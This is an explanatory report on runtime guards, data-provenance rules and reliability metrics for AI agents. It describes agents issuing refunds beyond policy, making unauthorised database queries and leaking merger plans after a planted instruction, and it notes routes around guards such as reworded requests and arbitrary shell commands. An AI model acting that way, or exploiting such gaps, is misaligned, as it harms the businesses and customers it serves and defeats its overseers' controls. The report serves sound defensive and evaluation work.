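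When GPT-4.1 had one attempt at each of 50 airline tasks, its success rate rose from 50% to 57.1% with the judge's questions alone, 68% with the code alone and 72% with both. The last two results differ by only two tasks, so the code seems to account for most of the improvement. In a larger test with three attempts per task, the number of airline tasks solved on all three attempts rose for four of six agents and fell for two. All eight agents improved on telecom tasks, but that gain disappeared when a different model played the customer.

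The gate also misses wrong calls that comply with the policy. Of the 101 wrong calls the researchers examined, 42 failed none of its compiled questions, because the questions represent the airline's policy and these calls went wrong on what the customer wanted. An agent that cancels the wrong one of a customer's two refundable bookings can do harm without breaking any rule.

### Delivering a rule, following it and enforcing it

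The Skilder study separates three things a company might mean when it says its agent "has" a policy: the policy reaches the agent, the agent follows it, or software prevents the agent from breaking it. The full study has 13 scenarios and six models, and three of the scenarios address this distinction. In them, a business customer wants a refund after an outage. The company's policy is to open a ticket, offer a 30-day extension, then offer a service credit, and refund up to $500 only if the customer declines both.

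The policy nearly always reached the agents. When the customer pushed for a refund, agents retrieved it in all 30 trials of each set-up. But they followed it to the end in only 20 trials when they could see all the tools, 19 when they used Skilder's roles and 9 when a coordinator passed the work to specialist agents.

The next scenario added a guard that blocked any refund until the agent had taken the earlier steps. Each row of this table covers 30 trials.

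| Set-up | Trials with a refund issued too early | Trials completed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| All tools visible, no guard | 9 | 20 |
| Specialist agents, no guard | 18 | 9 |
| Skilder roles, no guard | 5 | 25 |
| All tools visible, with guard | 0 | 27 |
| Skilder roles, with guard | 0 | 24 |

The guard stopped every early refund, with or without Skilder's roles. It did not clearly improve the rest of the agents' work. With Skilder's roles, the guard blocked a refund in 12 trials, and the agent then completed a valid refund in eight of them.

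A fourth scenario shows that a cap can limit the size of a wrong payment without preventing it. A user demanded an immediate $1,200 refund when the agent's limit was $500, and the right response was to pay nothing and escalate. Without a cap in the software, agents that could see every tool paid a refund in 54 of 60 trials. With Skilder, no refund exceeded $500, but in nine trials the agent paid exactly $500, which the customer had not agreed to accept instead. Those nine payments would have lost the company $4,500.

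### Is enforcement by code certain?

Fixed code always gives the same answer for the same inputs, but this alone does not guarantee that it enforces a policy correctly. Sankar and colleagues come closest to such a guarantee. They proved that their guard allows a call only if the call satisfies the formal rules. On τ²-bench, unguarded agents executed at least 33 calls that those rules forbid, while guarded agents executed none. The guarantee holds only if the data that the guard reads match the real state of the system and every consequential call passes through the guard. It also covers only the formal rules, which may differ from the policy that the company intended.

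*ToolGuardian* (2026), which checks tools with logical rules, states that "determinism is not the same as correctness." ToolGuard implements each rule as a separate function and allows a call only if every function passes. If the model put the airline's 24-hour rule in one function and its insurance rule in another, the check would refuse every uninsured economy passenger who tried to cancel an hour after booking, although the policy allows it.

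Code can also omit part of the policy. Sankar and colleagues wrote formal rules only for the part that a tool check can enforce. A separate judge model, which read the whole policy, flagged 9.7% of conversations without these checks and 5.6% of those with them. The judge makes mistakes, but some of the flags raised when the checks were in place probably reflect rules missing from the code.

Translating the code back into plain language can catch translation errors. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), a model that hasn't seen the original policy describes each generated rule, and the system compares the description with the source. A similar check in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) found 26 of 31 errors. The rules it missed had lost a condition or named the wrong object but stayed close to the original wording.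 A tired reviewer might also miss such an error, for example if "refund up to $50 on delivered orders" became "refund up to $50 on orders". Vague wording in the policy itself can also produce incomplete or incorrect rules, according to *Executable Governance for AI* (2025). Someone at the company has to decide what a vague rule means before anyone can write it as code.

Missing or wrong data causes other failures, as with the bank reversal that only the finance system records. VeriGuard's proof covers its code, but a language model still reads the agent's data and fills in the values that the code checks. If that model misreads the booking date, the code will give the wrong answer even though it runs as verified.

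Designers also have to choose what happens when a check can't run. Sankar and colleagues' system refuses the call, which is safer but over-blocks whenever data is missing. Decision Gate's code treats an error as no violation, so a call with missing data goes through unless the judge objects. If a check can't run, the shop should probably refuse a refund and pass the case to staff, but it could allow something harmless like updating a delivery note.

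Finally, an agent may have a route around the check. Decision Gate has one by design. After sending a data-changing call back twice, it lets the agent's next proposal run unchecked to avoid blocking the agent forever. That may be reasonable for raising success rates, but it isn't a hard limit. A filter on requests can also miss a rewording. In a demonstration by Shlomov and colleagues, a filter stops a request to delete every contact but lets a reworded version through, leaving an approval step as the only remaining safeguard for the database.

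General-purpose tools are a bigger problem. An agent that can run arbitrary commands on a company's computer may be able to send a payment without calling the refund tool. Sankar and colleagues block such tools altogether because their guard can't predict what the tools will do.

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that their agents had accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation, OpenAI in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and Anthropic in a disclosure that Anadolu Agency reported in July. These cases are more about the boundaries of a whole system than checks on single calls, but either kind of limit can stop an agent only if every route the agent could take passes through it.

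### What over-blocking costs

Guards differ widely in how much legitimate work they refuse. *TACT-Bench* (2026), a test of agents under conversational attack, compared two guards. Tool-Guard blocked 7.1% of the calls it checked, while a checklist-based guard blocked 32.2%. Some of those blocks were correct. But in 8.1% of the conversations with harmless users, the checklist guard blocked an authorised call and never let it through, which Tool-Guard never did. The agent failed the task in 100 of those 101 conversations.

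Testing a guard on real conversations can cut its false alarms sharply. In *Think Before You Act*, a model reviewed some of the calls that the first version of Decision Gate's code had flagged, and corrected the code where the flag was wrong. On unseen airline tasks, the share of correct data-changing calls that the code flagged fell from 11.3% to 1.4%. At those rates, if the shop's agent attempted 1,000 proper refunds a day, the guard would wrongly refuse 14 customers instead of 113.

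The researchers had less success with rules that need judgement. They switched off the airline's check on handovers to staff because it flagged 26% of the handovers in conversations that had otherwise succeeded. The shop should expect similar trouble if it tries to automate its rule about disputed charges.

Sometimes a guard can't allow every legitimate action without giving up protection. In a banking test in *NOMOS*, one rule let the agent pay only recipients whom the user had named or who appeared in past transactions. No payment reached the attacker's account. But when a user asked the agent to pay a bill from a file, the rule blocked that payment too, because the account number appeared only in the file. The rule can't easily distinguish a genuine invoice from an instruction planted in a document. Success on harmless tasks fell from 79.2% to 70.8%, but the size of the drop is uncertain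 because there were only 16 tasks.

The guard's refusal message also affects task success. In the τ²-bench tests by Sankar and colleagues, average task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when the message stated only that the call had not run. It was 70.9% when the message also named the broken rule and included a hint. This provides some support for the last step of ToolGuard, though the study ran each task only once per set-up.

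A raw count of blocked calls doesn't measure how much legitimate work a company is losing. *POLAR* (2026) breaks down 1,745 blocked decisions by cause and finds that its guard blocked too many returns and exchanges in retail, but it doesn't label each block as right or wrong. To measure the loss, the company needs cases where it already knows the right answer, and its own records are a good source. *NOMOS* tests new rules on recorded conversations in which an unguarded agent succeeded, and looks for rules that would have refused most of the calls. During development, this exposed a rule that would have refused 95.9% of them. The method needs no extra model or new test cases, so the company could run it before deploying the guard.

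## How are rules about sequences of actions enforced?

A guard that checks each tool call separately can apply every rule correctly and still miss harm caused by several calls together. Because the shop's $50 cap applies to each refund, its agent can pay one customer $40 ten times, or $400 in all. An agent preparing a report might read a confidential supplier contract, take notes, write a summary from them and later email the summary to someone outside the company. The agent has permission to read the contract and to send email. A filter that searches the email for the contract's wording may find nothing, because the agent has paraphrased it.

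### What the check has to remember

To stop the repeated refunds, the shop has to cap the total and keep a record of what it has already paid. It might choose $50 per customer in any 30 days:

```
before refund(customer, amount):
    paid = sum of refunds to this customer in the last 30 days
    if paid + amount > 50:
        block, and pass the case to staff
    else:
        record the refund, then pay it
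```

The second $40 refund would bring the total to $80, so the check blocks it. The record has to cover all of the shop's agents, since a customer who gets $40 in one chat can open another. If two agents check the same customer at the same moment, both may find a total of zero and pay. The software should check the total and record the new refund in one indivisible step.

The email rule depends on where the text came from:

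```
confidential(x) if x is a confidential record
confidential(x) if x was made using y, and confidential(y)

before send_email(recipient, body):
    if recipient is outside the company and confidential(body):
        block
```

The definition of "confidential" refers to itself, so it covers data passed through any number of steps, from the contract to the notes to the summary to the email. If one agent reads the contract and asks another to write the email, the software must also track the message between them.

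### A ledger of observed facts

The simplest kind of memory is a list of what the agent has looked up. *LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) keeps such a list for customer-service agents. When a tool returns a reservation, for example, ordinary code stores it at a fixed place in a ledger. The model sees the ledger at every turn, so it doesn't have to search a long conversation for the booking date. Before the agent changes anything, fixed code compares the proposed change with the ledger, then allows the change, returns it to the model with the rule it would break, or refuses it.

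In one airline test, a customer wanted to cancel an uninsured basic economy ticket and said she would not accept "no". Under this pressure, the model proposed the cancellation, but the check blocked it because the ledger recorded the fare class, the booking date and the lack of insurance. When the customer asked to add insurance retroactively, the agent refused and passed her to a supervisor.

Uddin and colleagues compared the ledger with a plain agent on four sets of tasks. With three open models, the ledger raised average success on a single attempt by 3.4 to 7.3 percentage points, and the share of tasks solved on all four attempts by 5.6 to 8.3 points. These averages give 20 telehealth tasks as much weight as 114 retail tasks. Weighting every task equally cuts the single-attempt gain for one model, Kimi K2.5, from 3.4 points to about one.

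Telecom is the main reason. Single-attempt success there fell with all three models, from 90.8% to 76.5% with Kimi. Customers in the telecom tasks can change settings themselves, and the ledger doesn't show these changes until the agent looks again, which may have contributed to the drop. The telehealth tasks had no policy check, but single-attempt success still rose by 7.5 to 10 points. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from better memory rather than enforcement, though 20 tasks is a small sample.

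This ledger would not reliably stop the ten refunds. It starts empty in each conversation and updates only when the agent reads a record, so a refund total would be out of date after every payment until the agent looked it up again. It also doesn't record which facts the agent used to write an email.

### Following data through several agents

FORGE, the system in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, tracks what each action may have depended on. It builds a graph of messages, tool calls and tool results, and links each one to whatever may have influenced it. It links a model's message to everything in the conversation history that the model received.

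The company writes its rules in Datalog, a language from database research. Each rule gives a conclusion and the conditions that make it true, and can refer to its own conclusion, as the email rule above does. Evaluation always finishes with a single answer, which is important when an agent is waiting for it. If any rule denies an action, the denial overrides every permission.

FORGE's own email rule is narrower than the one above. It blocks an outside email only if the email depends on both sensitive data and untrusted text, such as a document from a vendor. The rule is designed to stop planted instructions, so it would not block an agent that leaked the contract by mistake without having read anything untrusted. In a small test with an older model, GPT-4.1-mini, a planted instruction got the agent to send secret merger plans to an outsider in all five trials, despite a prompt telling it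 not to leak data. With FORGE's rule, the agent never sent the plans to an outsider, and it still sent a legitimate internal summary every time.

Rules can also use running totals. For a coding agent, the researchers wrote a rule that blocks further edits once more than 1,000 lines are waiting for a security scan. The total includes only edits the agent has already made, so the edit that crosses the limit goes through. This is acceptable because another rule requires a scan before the agent publishes the code. But a refund rule written the same way would stop the third $40 payment instead of the second. Datalog also has no built-in notion of time, so someone would have to program the 30-day window by hand.

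The researchers tested FORGE on MALADE, a system of five specialised agents that looks for links between drugs and health problems. An agent had to get a supervisor's approval before querying the US drug regulator's database, and the approval was valid only for that session. The agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials without FORGE and none with it. They reached the right answer in every trial, with or without FORGE. FORGE increased the average trial time from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds, largely because blocked agents had to obtain approval and try again.

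On τ²-bench, FORGE raised average single-attempt success from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. The average share of airline tasks solved on all four attempts rose from 58.0% to 67.3%, but results differed widely between models. GPT-5.2 rose from 34% to 62%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 76% to 68%. The check typically took less than a millisecond, and the average time per airline task rose from 67.1 to 70.7 seconds.

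FORGE guarantees compliance with its formal rules under the same conditions as the guard that Sankar and colleagues built, but those rules can be too loose. The airline rules require the customer's confirmation before any change to a booking, but they accept a confirmation from anywhere in the conversation. A "yes" to changing one reservation could therefore satisfy the check for cancelling another. A sequence rule has to check both that the earlier step happened and that it concerned the same booking.

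### Actions hidden inside a command

FORGE covers only the tools and web libraries that its developers have connected to it, so a coding agent that can run arbitrary commands may still be able to bypass it.

Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) designed Tether for such agents. It runs each command in a temporary layer over the computer's files, records the command's requests to the operating system and holds its outgoing network traffic. It then translates what happened into simple actions of eleven kinds, such as "read", "copy" and "upload", and checks them against the policy. If the policy permits them all, Tether keeps the changes and releases the traffic. Otherwise it discards both.

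Every file has a sensitivity label, and a copy inherits the label of the original. In one example, an agent uploads a harmless status report, copies a confidential server inventory over it, and runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second.

Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy language in Lean, a system for writing proofs that a computer can check. Some of their proofs hold for every policy in the language. For example, adding a permissive rule can never cancel an existing denial. They also proved seven properties of the 24-rule policy that they used in their tests. These hold from any starting state and over any number of permitted actions:

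- Secret data never reaches the agent's working memory, if the memory holds none at the start.
- Secret data never leaves the local machines, and sensitive data goes only to them or to the application's own services.
- The agent cannot gain administrator rights after reading sensitive or untrusted data.
- The agent cannot change protected system files, apart from listed exceptions.
- After reading sensitive or untrusted data, the agent loses those exceptions too, except for cache files.
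- The agent cannot send anything to a banned host.
- If the company lists approved hosts, the agent cannot contact any outside the list, the local network and the application's services.

The proofs cover sequences of the eleven simple actions, not commands on a real computer. They hold on a real computer only if the operating system, the tracing, the temporary file layer and the network proxy all work, the translation into simple actions misses nothing, and the company has labelled its files correctly. Sistla and colleagues tested the translation on randomly generated workflows and had another agent attack it, but they did not prove it correct. The attack success rate started at 40%. The gaps they found included hard links, which give one file several names. After repairs, the rate fell to zero on ten tasks.

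In recorded runs of coding agents, Tether blocked all 344 attacks and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7%. Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a model reviews the commands, caught 91.6% of the attacks and wrongly blocked 9.7% of the harmless runs. When Auto Mode was given Tether's policy as text, it caught 89.2% of the attacks and wrongly blocked 3.5% of the harmless runs.

The comparison favours Tether because it includes only runs in which Tether could trace and model every action. Sistla and colleagues also refined their policy on benchmark runs, so its false-alarm rate may be higher elsewhere. By their count, 28.2% of runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other require a judgement about content that no formal monitor can make, such as whether code in a permitted file is malicious. Tether also can't yet count actions or follow data between agents, so it could enforce a version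 of the email rule for a single agent but not the rule about the refund total.

### A ceiling on expected violations

So far each rule has given a yes or no. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, subtitled *Policies on Paths*, propose a probability instead. For each policy, a function takes four inputs: the agent's identity, the path it has followed so far, the action it proposes next, and a record shared by all of the organisation's agents. The function returns the probability p that the action would violate that policy. With n policies, the combined risk of the action is:

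```
v = 1 − (1 − p1) × (1 − p2) × ... × (1 − pn)
```

If ten policies each return a 5% risk of violation, the formula gives a combined risk of about 40%. This is the true chance of at least one violation only if the violations are independent. If two policies each return 50% because of the same doubt about the same email, the formula gives 75%, but the real risk may still be 50%. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that many low scores could together block an action that no single policy would block.

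Depending on the combined risk, the software lets the action proceed, pauses it for approval or a correction, or blocks it and ends the task. The organisation also sets a ceiling, B, on expected violations across all its agents:

```
complete as much useful work as possible, while keeping
    expected sum of v at the last step of each task ≤ B
```

With a ceiling of 0.1 and 50 conversations under way, the average conversation could carry a risk of 0.2%. This design is appealing because it makes the trade-off between risk and completed work explicit.

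Using only the risk at the last step can miss earlier risky actions. One of the paper's sample policies scores an outside email by the most sensitive data the agent has touched, and scores any other action as zero. If a risky email goes through and the agent then finishes by closing the ticket, that policy adds nothing to the final sum. To fix this, the ceiling would need to count the risk of every action that ran, or each policy would have to carry earlier risks forward.

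The ceiling is only a proposal, and the paper reports no experiments. Kyvvu, a company where Kaptein and Khan work, has built part of the design into a product that checks actions before they run and keeps one record for each task and another for the whole organisation. But the organisation-wide record can lag when many agents work at once, so two simultaneous refunds could both get through. The product's scores are ratings of severity, not tested probabilities. The ceiling is meaningful only if about 70% of the actions that a policy scores at 0.7 are real violations. Kaptein and colleagues write that nobody yet has enough labelled records to check this.

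### Labels that spread

Tracking where data came from can block too many actions, because nearly everything an agent does depends on nearly everything it has read. The FORGE study measured this effect using AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool results contain planted instructions. The agent ran on GPT-4o, and every set-up repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results as a basic defence.

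| Added defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| Filter that limits the agent to tools the request seems to need | 3.1% | 73.4% |
| FORGE, rules on the origin of each action | 0.9% | 62.5% |
| FORGE, strict labels | 0.6% | 33.2% |

Under strict labels, an agent that had read anything untrusted could take no consequential action. Under the rules on origin, permission depended instead on whether the user had requested that particular action and where its target came from. These rules let in about as few attacks as strict labels and allowed agents to complete almost twice as many harmless tasks. Task completion was still 21 points lower than with the basic defence. For low-stakes work, the simple tool filter might be better.

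Under strict labels, the shop's agent could do very little after reading its first ticket, because every customer message is untrusted text and every order contains personal data. Tether limits the spread of labels somewhat, because copying a file passes its label to the copy without marking the agent's memory. But searching a folder opens every file in it, and Tether then has to count them all as read by the agent. Reads of secret or sensitive files, including those opened by such searches, caused 17 of Tether's 74 false alarms.

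### Who keeps the records and writes the rules?

The records take work to set up and maintain. With LedgerAgent, a developer has to specify where each tool's results go and write the checks by hand. The published tests used 28 checks. Kaptein and colleagues recommend stopping the agents if the system that holds a shared record fails and regulation requires the guarantee. They also point out that a log of everything the agents read contains the data that the company wants to protect, so the log needs its own access controls.

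Sequence rules are also hard for ordinary staff to write. FORGE's airline policy has several dozen rules. Sistla and colleagues produced their 24 rules through repeated rounds of drafting by a language model, testing and proof. They note that the security community took about five years to develop practical policies for SELinux, a Linux security system. Proofs can make review easier, since a proven property such as "secret data never leaves the local machines" is much simpler to approve than the rules behind it.

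Some rules still need a model's judgement. In a demonstration of FORGE with personal assistants, a manager's agent asked whether an employee was free that week. The employee's agent drafted a reply that mentioned his medical appointments, and a rule sent the draft back until it gave only the times. The rule relied on a language model to recognise private reasons, so a cleverly worded reply could still reveal them.

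Kaptein and colleagues suggest that programmers build templates and compliance staff fill in the values. They would run each new rule in a mode that only flags violations before letting it block anything. Templates suit the refund total, where staff need to choose only an amount and a period. The email rule is harder to fit into a template because someone first has to decide which of the company's records are confidential.

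## How is an agent's reliability measured?

Suppose the shop tests two agents on its refund cases. Agent A always solves the same 80% of cases and always fails the other 20%. Agent B has an 80% chance of solving any case on each try. Both average 80%, so running each case once won't distinguish them.

Running each case several times does separate them. If p is an agent's chance of success on a given task, three measures follow, each averaged over all tasks:

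```
pass^k (succeeds on all k attempts)        = mean of p^k
pass@k (succeeds on at least one of k)     = mean of 1 − (1 − p)^k
outcome consistency                        = mean of (2p − 1)²
```

Outcome consistency is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at each task, and 0 if every task is a coin toss.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| pass^5 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
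| pass@5 | 0.80 | 0.9997 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

In practice nobody knows p, so testers estimate pass^k from repeated runs. If an agent succeeds on c of n attempts at a task, the estimate is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes. With four successes in five attempts, six of the ten possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.60. Squaring the observed success rate of 0.8 gives 0.64, but this method gives slightly too high an estimate on average.

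Repeated trials matter to the shop even though each customer's case arrives only once, because they show whether an agent's failures are predictable. Over 2,000 conversations, each agent would fail about 400 times. Agent A fails on the same kinds of case every time, so the shop can identify them and send them to staff, which it can't do with agent B because that agent's failures could come anywhere. But agent B nearly always succeeds if it can keep trying and something can recognise and undo its failed attempts. This is realistic for code that has to pass a set of tests, so pass@k is a reasonable measure there. It is a poor measure for refunds, because a second attempt doesn't recover money that the first attempt sent to the wrong person.

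### Twelve metrics in four dimensions

At the ICML conference in 2026, Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton presented the broadest set of measurements of reliability, which they divide into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used a subset of 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing, reading files and reasoning over several steps, and 26 τ-bench airline tasks with verified answers.

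Each agent attempted every task five times under normal conditions. The researchers then repeated the tasks with faults in the tools, with reformatted data and with reworded instructions. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. A separate model, GPT-4o, checked the transcripts for violations.

The table uses the scores in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which averages the two benchmarks. Higher is better throughout.

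| Dimension | Metric | What it measures | Range across the 15 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether attempts at the same task end the same way | 0.55–0.87 |
| | Choice of actions | How similar the mix of actions is between runs | 0.77–0.90 |
| | Order of actions | How similar the sequence of actions is between runs | 0.58–0.78 |
| | Resources | How steady the cost, time and number of calls are | 0.68–0.81 |
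| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with tool errors, divided by normal accuracy | 0.81–1.00 |
| | Environment | Accuracy with reformatted data, divided by normal accuracy | 0.82–1.00 |
| | Prompt | Accuracy with reworded instructions, divided by normal accuracy | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | How closely confidence matches the success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| | Discrimination | How well confidence separates successes from failures; chance is 0.5 | 0.54–0.75 |
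| | Brier score | Calibration and discrimination together | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a violation | 0.67–0.99 |
| | Harm | How mild the violations are when they occur | 0.39–0.88 |

The two action metrics can differ sharply. Suppose the refund agent verifies the customer and then pays in one run, but pays and then verifies in the next. The first metric is 1 because the mix of actions is identical. The second metric counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, divides by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracts the result from 1. Here, two changes are needed and each sequence has two actions, so the score is 0. The difference would matter to the shop because the second run broke its identity rule.

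The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with the Brier score standing for predictability. Safety has a separate score:

```
safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity)
```

A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium-severity one as 0.5 and a high-severity one as 1. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall score because an agent could behave safely 99% of the time, cause a catastrophe in the remaining 1% and still have an excellent average. They would treat any fall in safety as a separate constraint on deployment.

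But their safety score is itself an average, so an agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a severe violation in 1%. The shop would need to look at the severe violations directly, since one of them might delete its order database.

### What the tests found

Outcome consistency was low. GPT-5.5, OpenAI's newest model in the study, scored 0.71. With five attempts per task, this implies that all five ended the same way on roughly 55% to 70% of tasks. On the rest, the agent succeeded in some attempts and failed in others.

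The Princeton researchers corrected this metric after the preprint. The original formula gave a task zero unless every attempt had the same result, so the overall score was the share of tasks with unanimous results. The range of 30% to 75% in the researchers' announcement, *New Paper*, is still informative if read as that share, although it covers only the older models. The corrected formula gives partial credit, but with so few runs it overstates the consistency of erratic agents. Agent B, whose true consistency is 0.36, would score about 0.49 on average, because it would succeed five times out of five on a third of tasks by luck.

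A consistent agent may also fail consistently. The least accurate agent in the study solved 16.7% of tasks but had an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than GPT-5.5's. Smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways of solving a task and so vary more between runs. Every agent was more consistent in which actions it chose than in their order. The resource scores correspond to cost, time and calls typically varying by about 21% to 39% of the mean.

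Agents handled faults and reformatted data well, but both tests were mild. Eight of the 15 agents scored 1.00 on faults. The published code starts a fault on 20% of tool calls, then retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery on successive retries. Only about 2% of calls would therefore return an error to the agent (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). The data changes were small, such as renaming "flight_number" to "flightNumber" or writing 14:00 as 2:00 PM.

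Agents lost more accuracy when their instructions were reworded. GPT-4o rewrote each task five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. The agent with the best overall reliability score had a prompt robustness of 0.84, which means that an agent solving 75% of tasks as originally worded would solve 63% after rewording. For several models, accuracy dropped more on GAIA than on τ-bench, probably because an agent that misreads an open-ended question can spend the whole task searching for the wrong thing. Some of the drop could also come from rewrites that lost information. GPT-4o was told to keep all of it, but the only filter that Rabanser and colleagues describe removed rewrites of fewer than ten characters.

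Newer models, especially Claude models, were much better calibrated. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models did worse than their predecessors. The most accurate agent in the study, at 80.0%, had a discrimination score of 0.54, barely above chance. Its average confidence was fairly close to its actual accuracy, but staff could hardly have used its confidence in individual cases to pick out the ones that went wrong.

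The τ-bench results are less encouraging than the upward trend suggests. All the agents were overconfident, and for most of them, setting aside the least confident attempts improved accuracy no more than setting aside random ones. The exceptions, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, improved only modestly. The agents also rated their confidence only after they had finished.

Recent models committed far fewer violations. GPT-5.5 had a compliance score of 0.96, so the judge found a violation in about 4% of tasks. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives safety scores of 1.00 on GAIA and 0.96 on τ-bench, which suggests nearly all the harm came from customer service tasks. Across models, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

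Rabanser and colleagues' main conclusion is that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy. Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the newer models because fault and environment scores were already near their maximum, which left the overall score less room to rise. Scores for outcome consistency and discrimination had room to rise but stayed flat, so they support the conclusion better.

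### Errors in the tests themselves

Cuadron and colleagues found errors, such as wrong answers or ambiguous instructions, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, which left a verified set of 26. Rabanser and colleagues compared results on the full and verified sets. Accuracy was much higher on the verified set. Predictability and safety also improved for almost every agent, but consistency and robustness showed no dependable change.

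According to Princeton's *Agent* page for o1, an OpenAI model from December 2024, removing the faulty tasks from the preprint's results raised the model's accuracy from 49.6% to 72.3% and its predictability from 0.64 to 0.75. An agent that is confident in a correct solution looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. A company that tests an agent against its own past cases could misjudge the agent in the same way if staff handled some of those cases badly.

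Agents could find the answers to GAIA's questions. The agent's folder contained a file with the correct answer, some file paths revealed the benchmark's name, and several websites host the answers. Princeton fixed these problems before producing the final results.

### Will better models make these measures redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that we can't yet rely on better models to be more reliable, because current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and new benchmarks keep getting harder. They accept that an agent that never failed would be perfectly consistent, and could state 100% confidence and always be right. Until agents reach that point, two with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, as agents A and B do. High accuracy on a benchmark also doesn't show how an agent copes with different wording.

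Their own results give the objection some support. The six agents with the highest overall reliability are the six most accurate, and the possible range of outcome consistency narrows as accuracy rises. At 80% average success, outcome consistency can be anywhere from 0.36 to 1, while at 99% it must be at least 0.96. But even at 99%, an agent whose failures are random has a pass^100 of only 0.37. The shop, which has 2,000 conversations a day, would need an agent with extremely high accuracy before the pattern of failures stopped mattering.

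The study's results call for caution because they cover only two benchmarks, and the τ-bench part has so few tasks that each one accounts for almost four percentage points of the result. Each benchmark used a single agent design, meaning the prompts, tools and control software around the model, and another design could produce a different reliability profile. The researchers used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to judge violations, and it may have missed some or reported others that didn't occur. They turned off the deliberate randomness in the model's choice of words where the settings allowed it, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than the agents tested.

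Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, set a stricter standard, drawn from older branches of engineering. They require a claim of reliability to have a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions and evidence from the exact configuration in use. If the prompt, the policy, a tool or any other part of that configuration changes, the organisation has to retest whatever the change affects. By this standard, no public benchmark can establish that the shop's agent is reliable. Rabanser and colleagues mostly agree with this direction, but argue that nobody can yet specify the full range of conditions an agent will meet, so measurement has to start before the definitions are settled.

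### Twenty attempts at each business task

Thinkingbox, a benchmark from Microsoft released in August 2026, tests newer models on many more tasks. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) ran each model 20 times on 507 tasks in retail, travel booking, car insurance, a bank's internal IT support and a consulting firm's IT and HR support. A simulated user makes a request and gives further details only when the agent asks. Programs then check the final records for wrong, missing or extra changes. Thirty tasks also include a check of what the agent told the user.

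Claude Opus 5 had the highest average success, 66.5%, and a pass^20 of 47.5%. Kimi-K3, an open model from Moonshot AI, averaged 57.4%, only nine points lower, but its pass^20 was 17.6%. Opus 5 is therefore much closer to agent A. With a 66.5% chance of success on every task, Opus 5 would have solved almost none of them 20 times in a row.

The smaller Qwen3.8-27B is closer to agent B. It solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once but only 10.9% every time, so its result varied between attempts on 78% of them. A company that saw only the model's best attempt at each task would think it was nearly ready to work alone.

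Success also depended heavily on the type of business. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 68.6% of attempts at retail tasks but 8.3% of attempts at car insurance tasks. Opus 5 succeeded on 80.7% in retail and 50.0% in booking, where GPT-5.4 reached 68.1%. A firm can't assume that a model that handles refunds well will also handle insurance claims well.

Li and colleagues sorted the failed attempts by their main visible symptom. On average, 80% involved trouble with tools, where the agent didn't recover from an error, an unmet condition or a failed search, and sometimes carried on as if the action had worked. For Opus 5, the share was 96%. In another 10%, the agent changed the records but got the change wrong, for example by updating the wrong record. The rest were mostly incomplete or contradictory replies, plus some cases where the agent never made the required change.

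This is compatible with the high fault scores at Princeton because the errors are different. A timeout usually goes away if the software tries again, but when a tool won't close a claim because a document is missing, the agent has to work out what is missing and get it. The sorting may exaggerate the role of tools, because each failure got only one label and Li and colleagues don't present the labels as causes.

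Repeated attempts in Thinkingbox are not exact repeats either, because the simulated user can word its replies differently each time. The results therefore reflect both the agent's consistency and its robustness to changes in wording, without separating the two. This is closer to what a company would experience, but real customers could be harder to deal with because the simulated users are cooperative and never change their goal.

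### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures how success falls as tasks get longer. It records how long skilled people take to do each task, mostly in software, and fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which the curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts success four times in five. The curve has roughly this form, where t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls:

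```
chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)
```

The gap between the two horizons shows how much shorter tasks must be for an agent to complete them more reliably. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of ten hours and an 80% horizon of two. The same curve predicts 95% success on tasks of about 20 minutes, and 99% on tasks of about three minutes. The last figure is only a rough estimate, because at such high success rates a few badly specified tasks can determine the result. But it shows why a company can't leave an agent unsupervised for ten hours just because its 50% horizon is ten hours.

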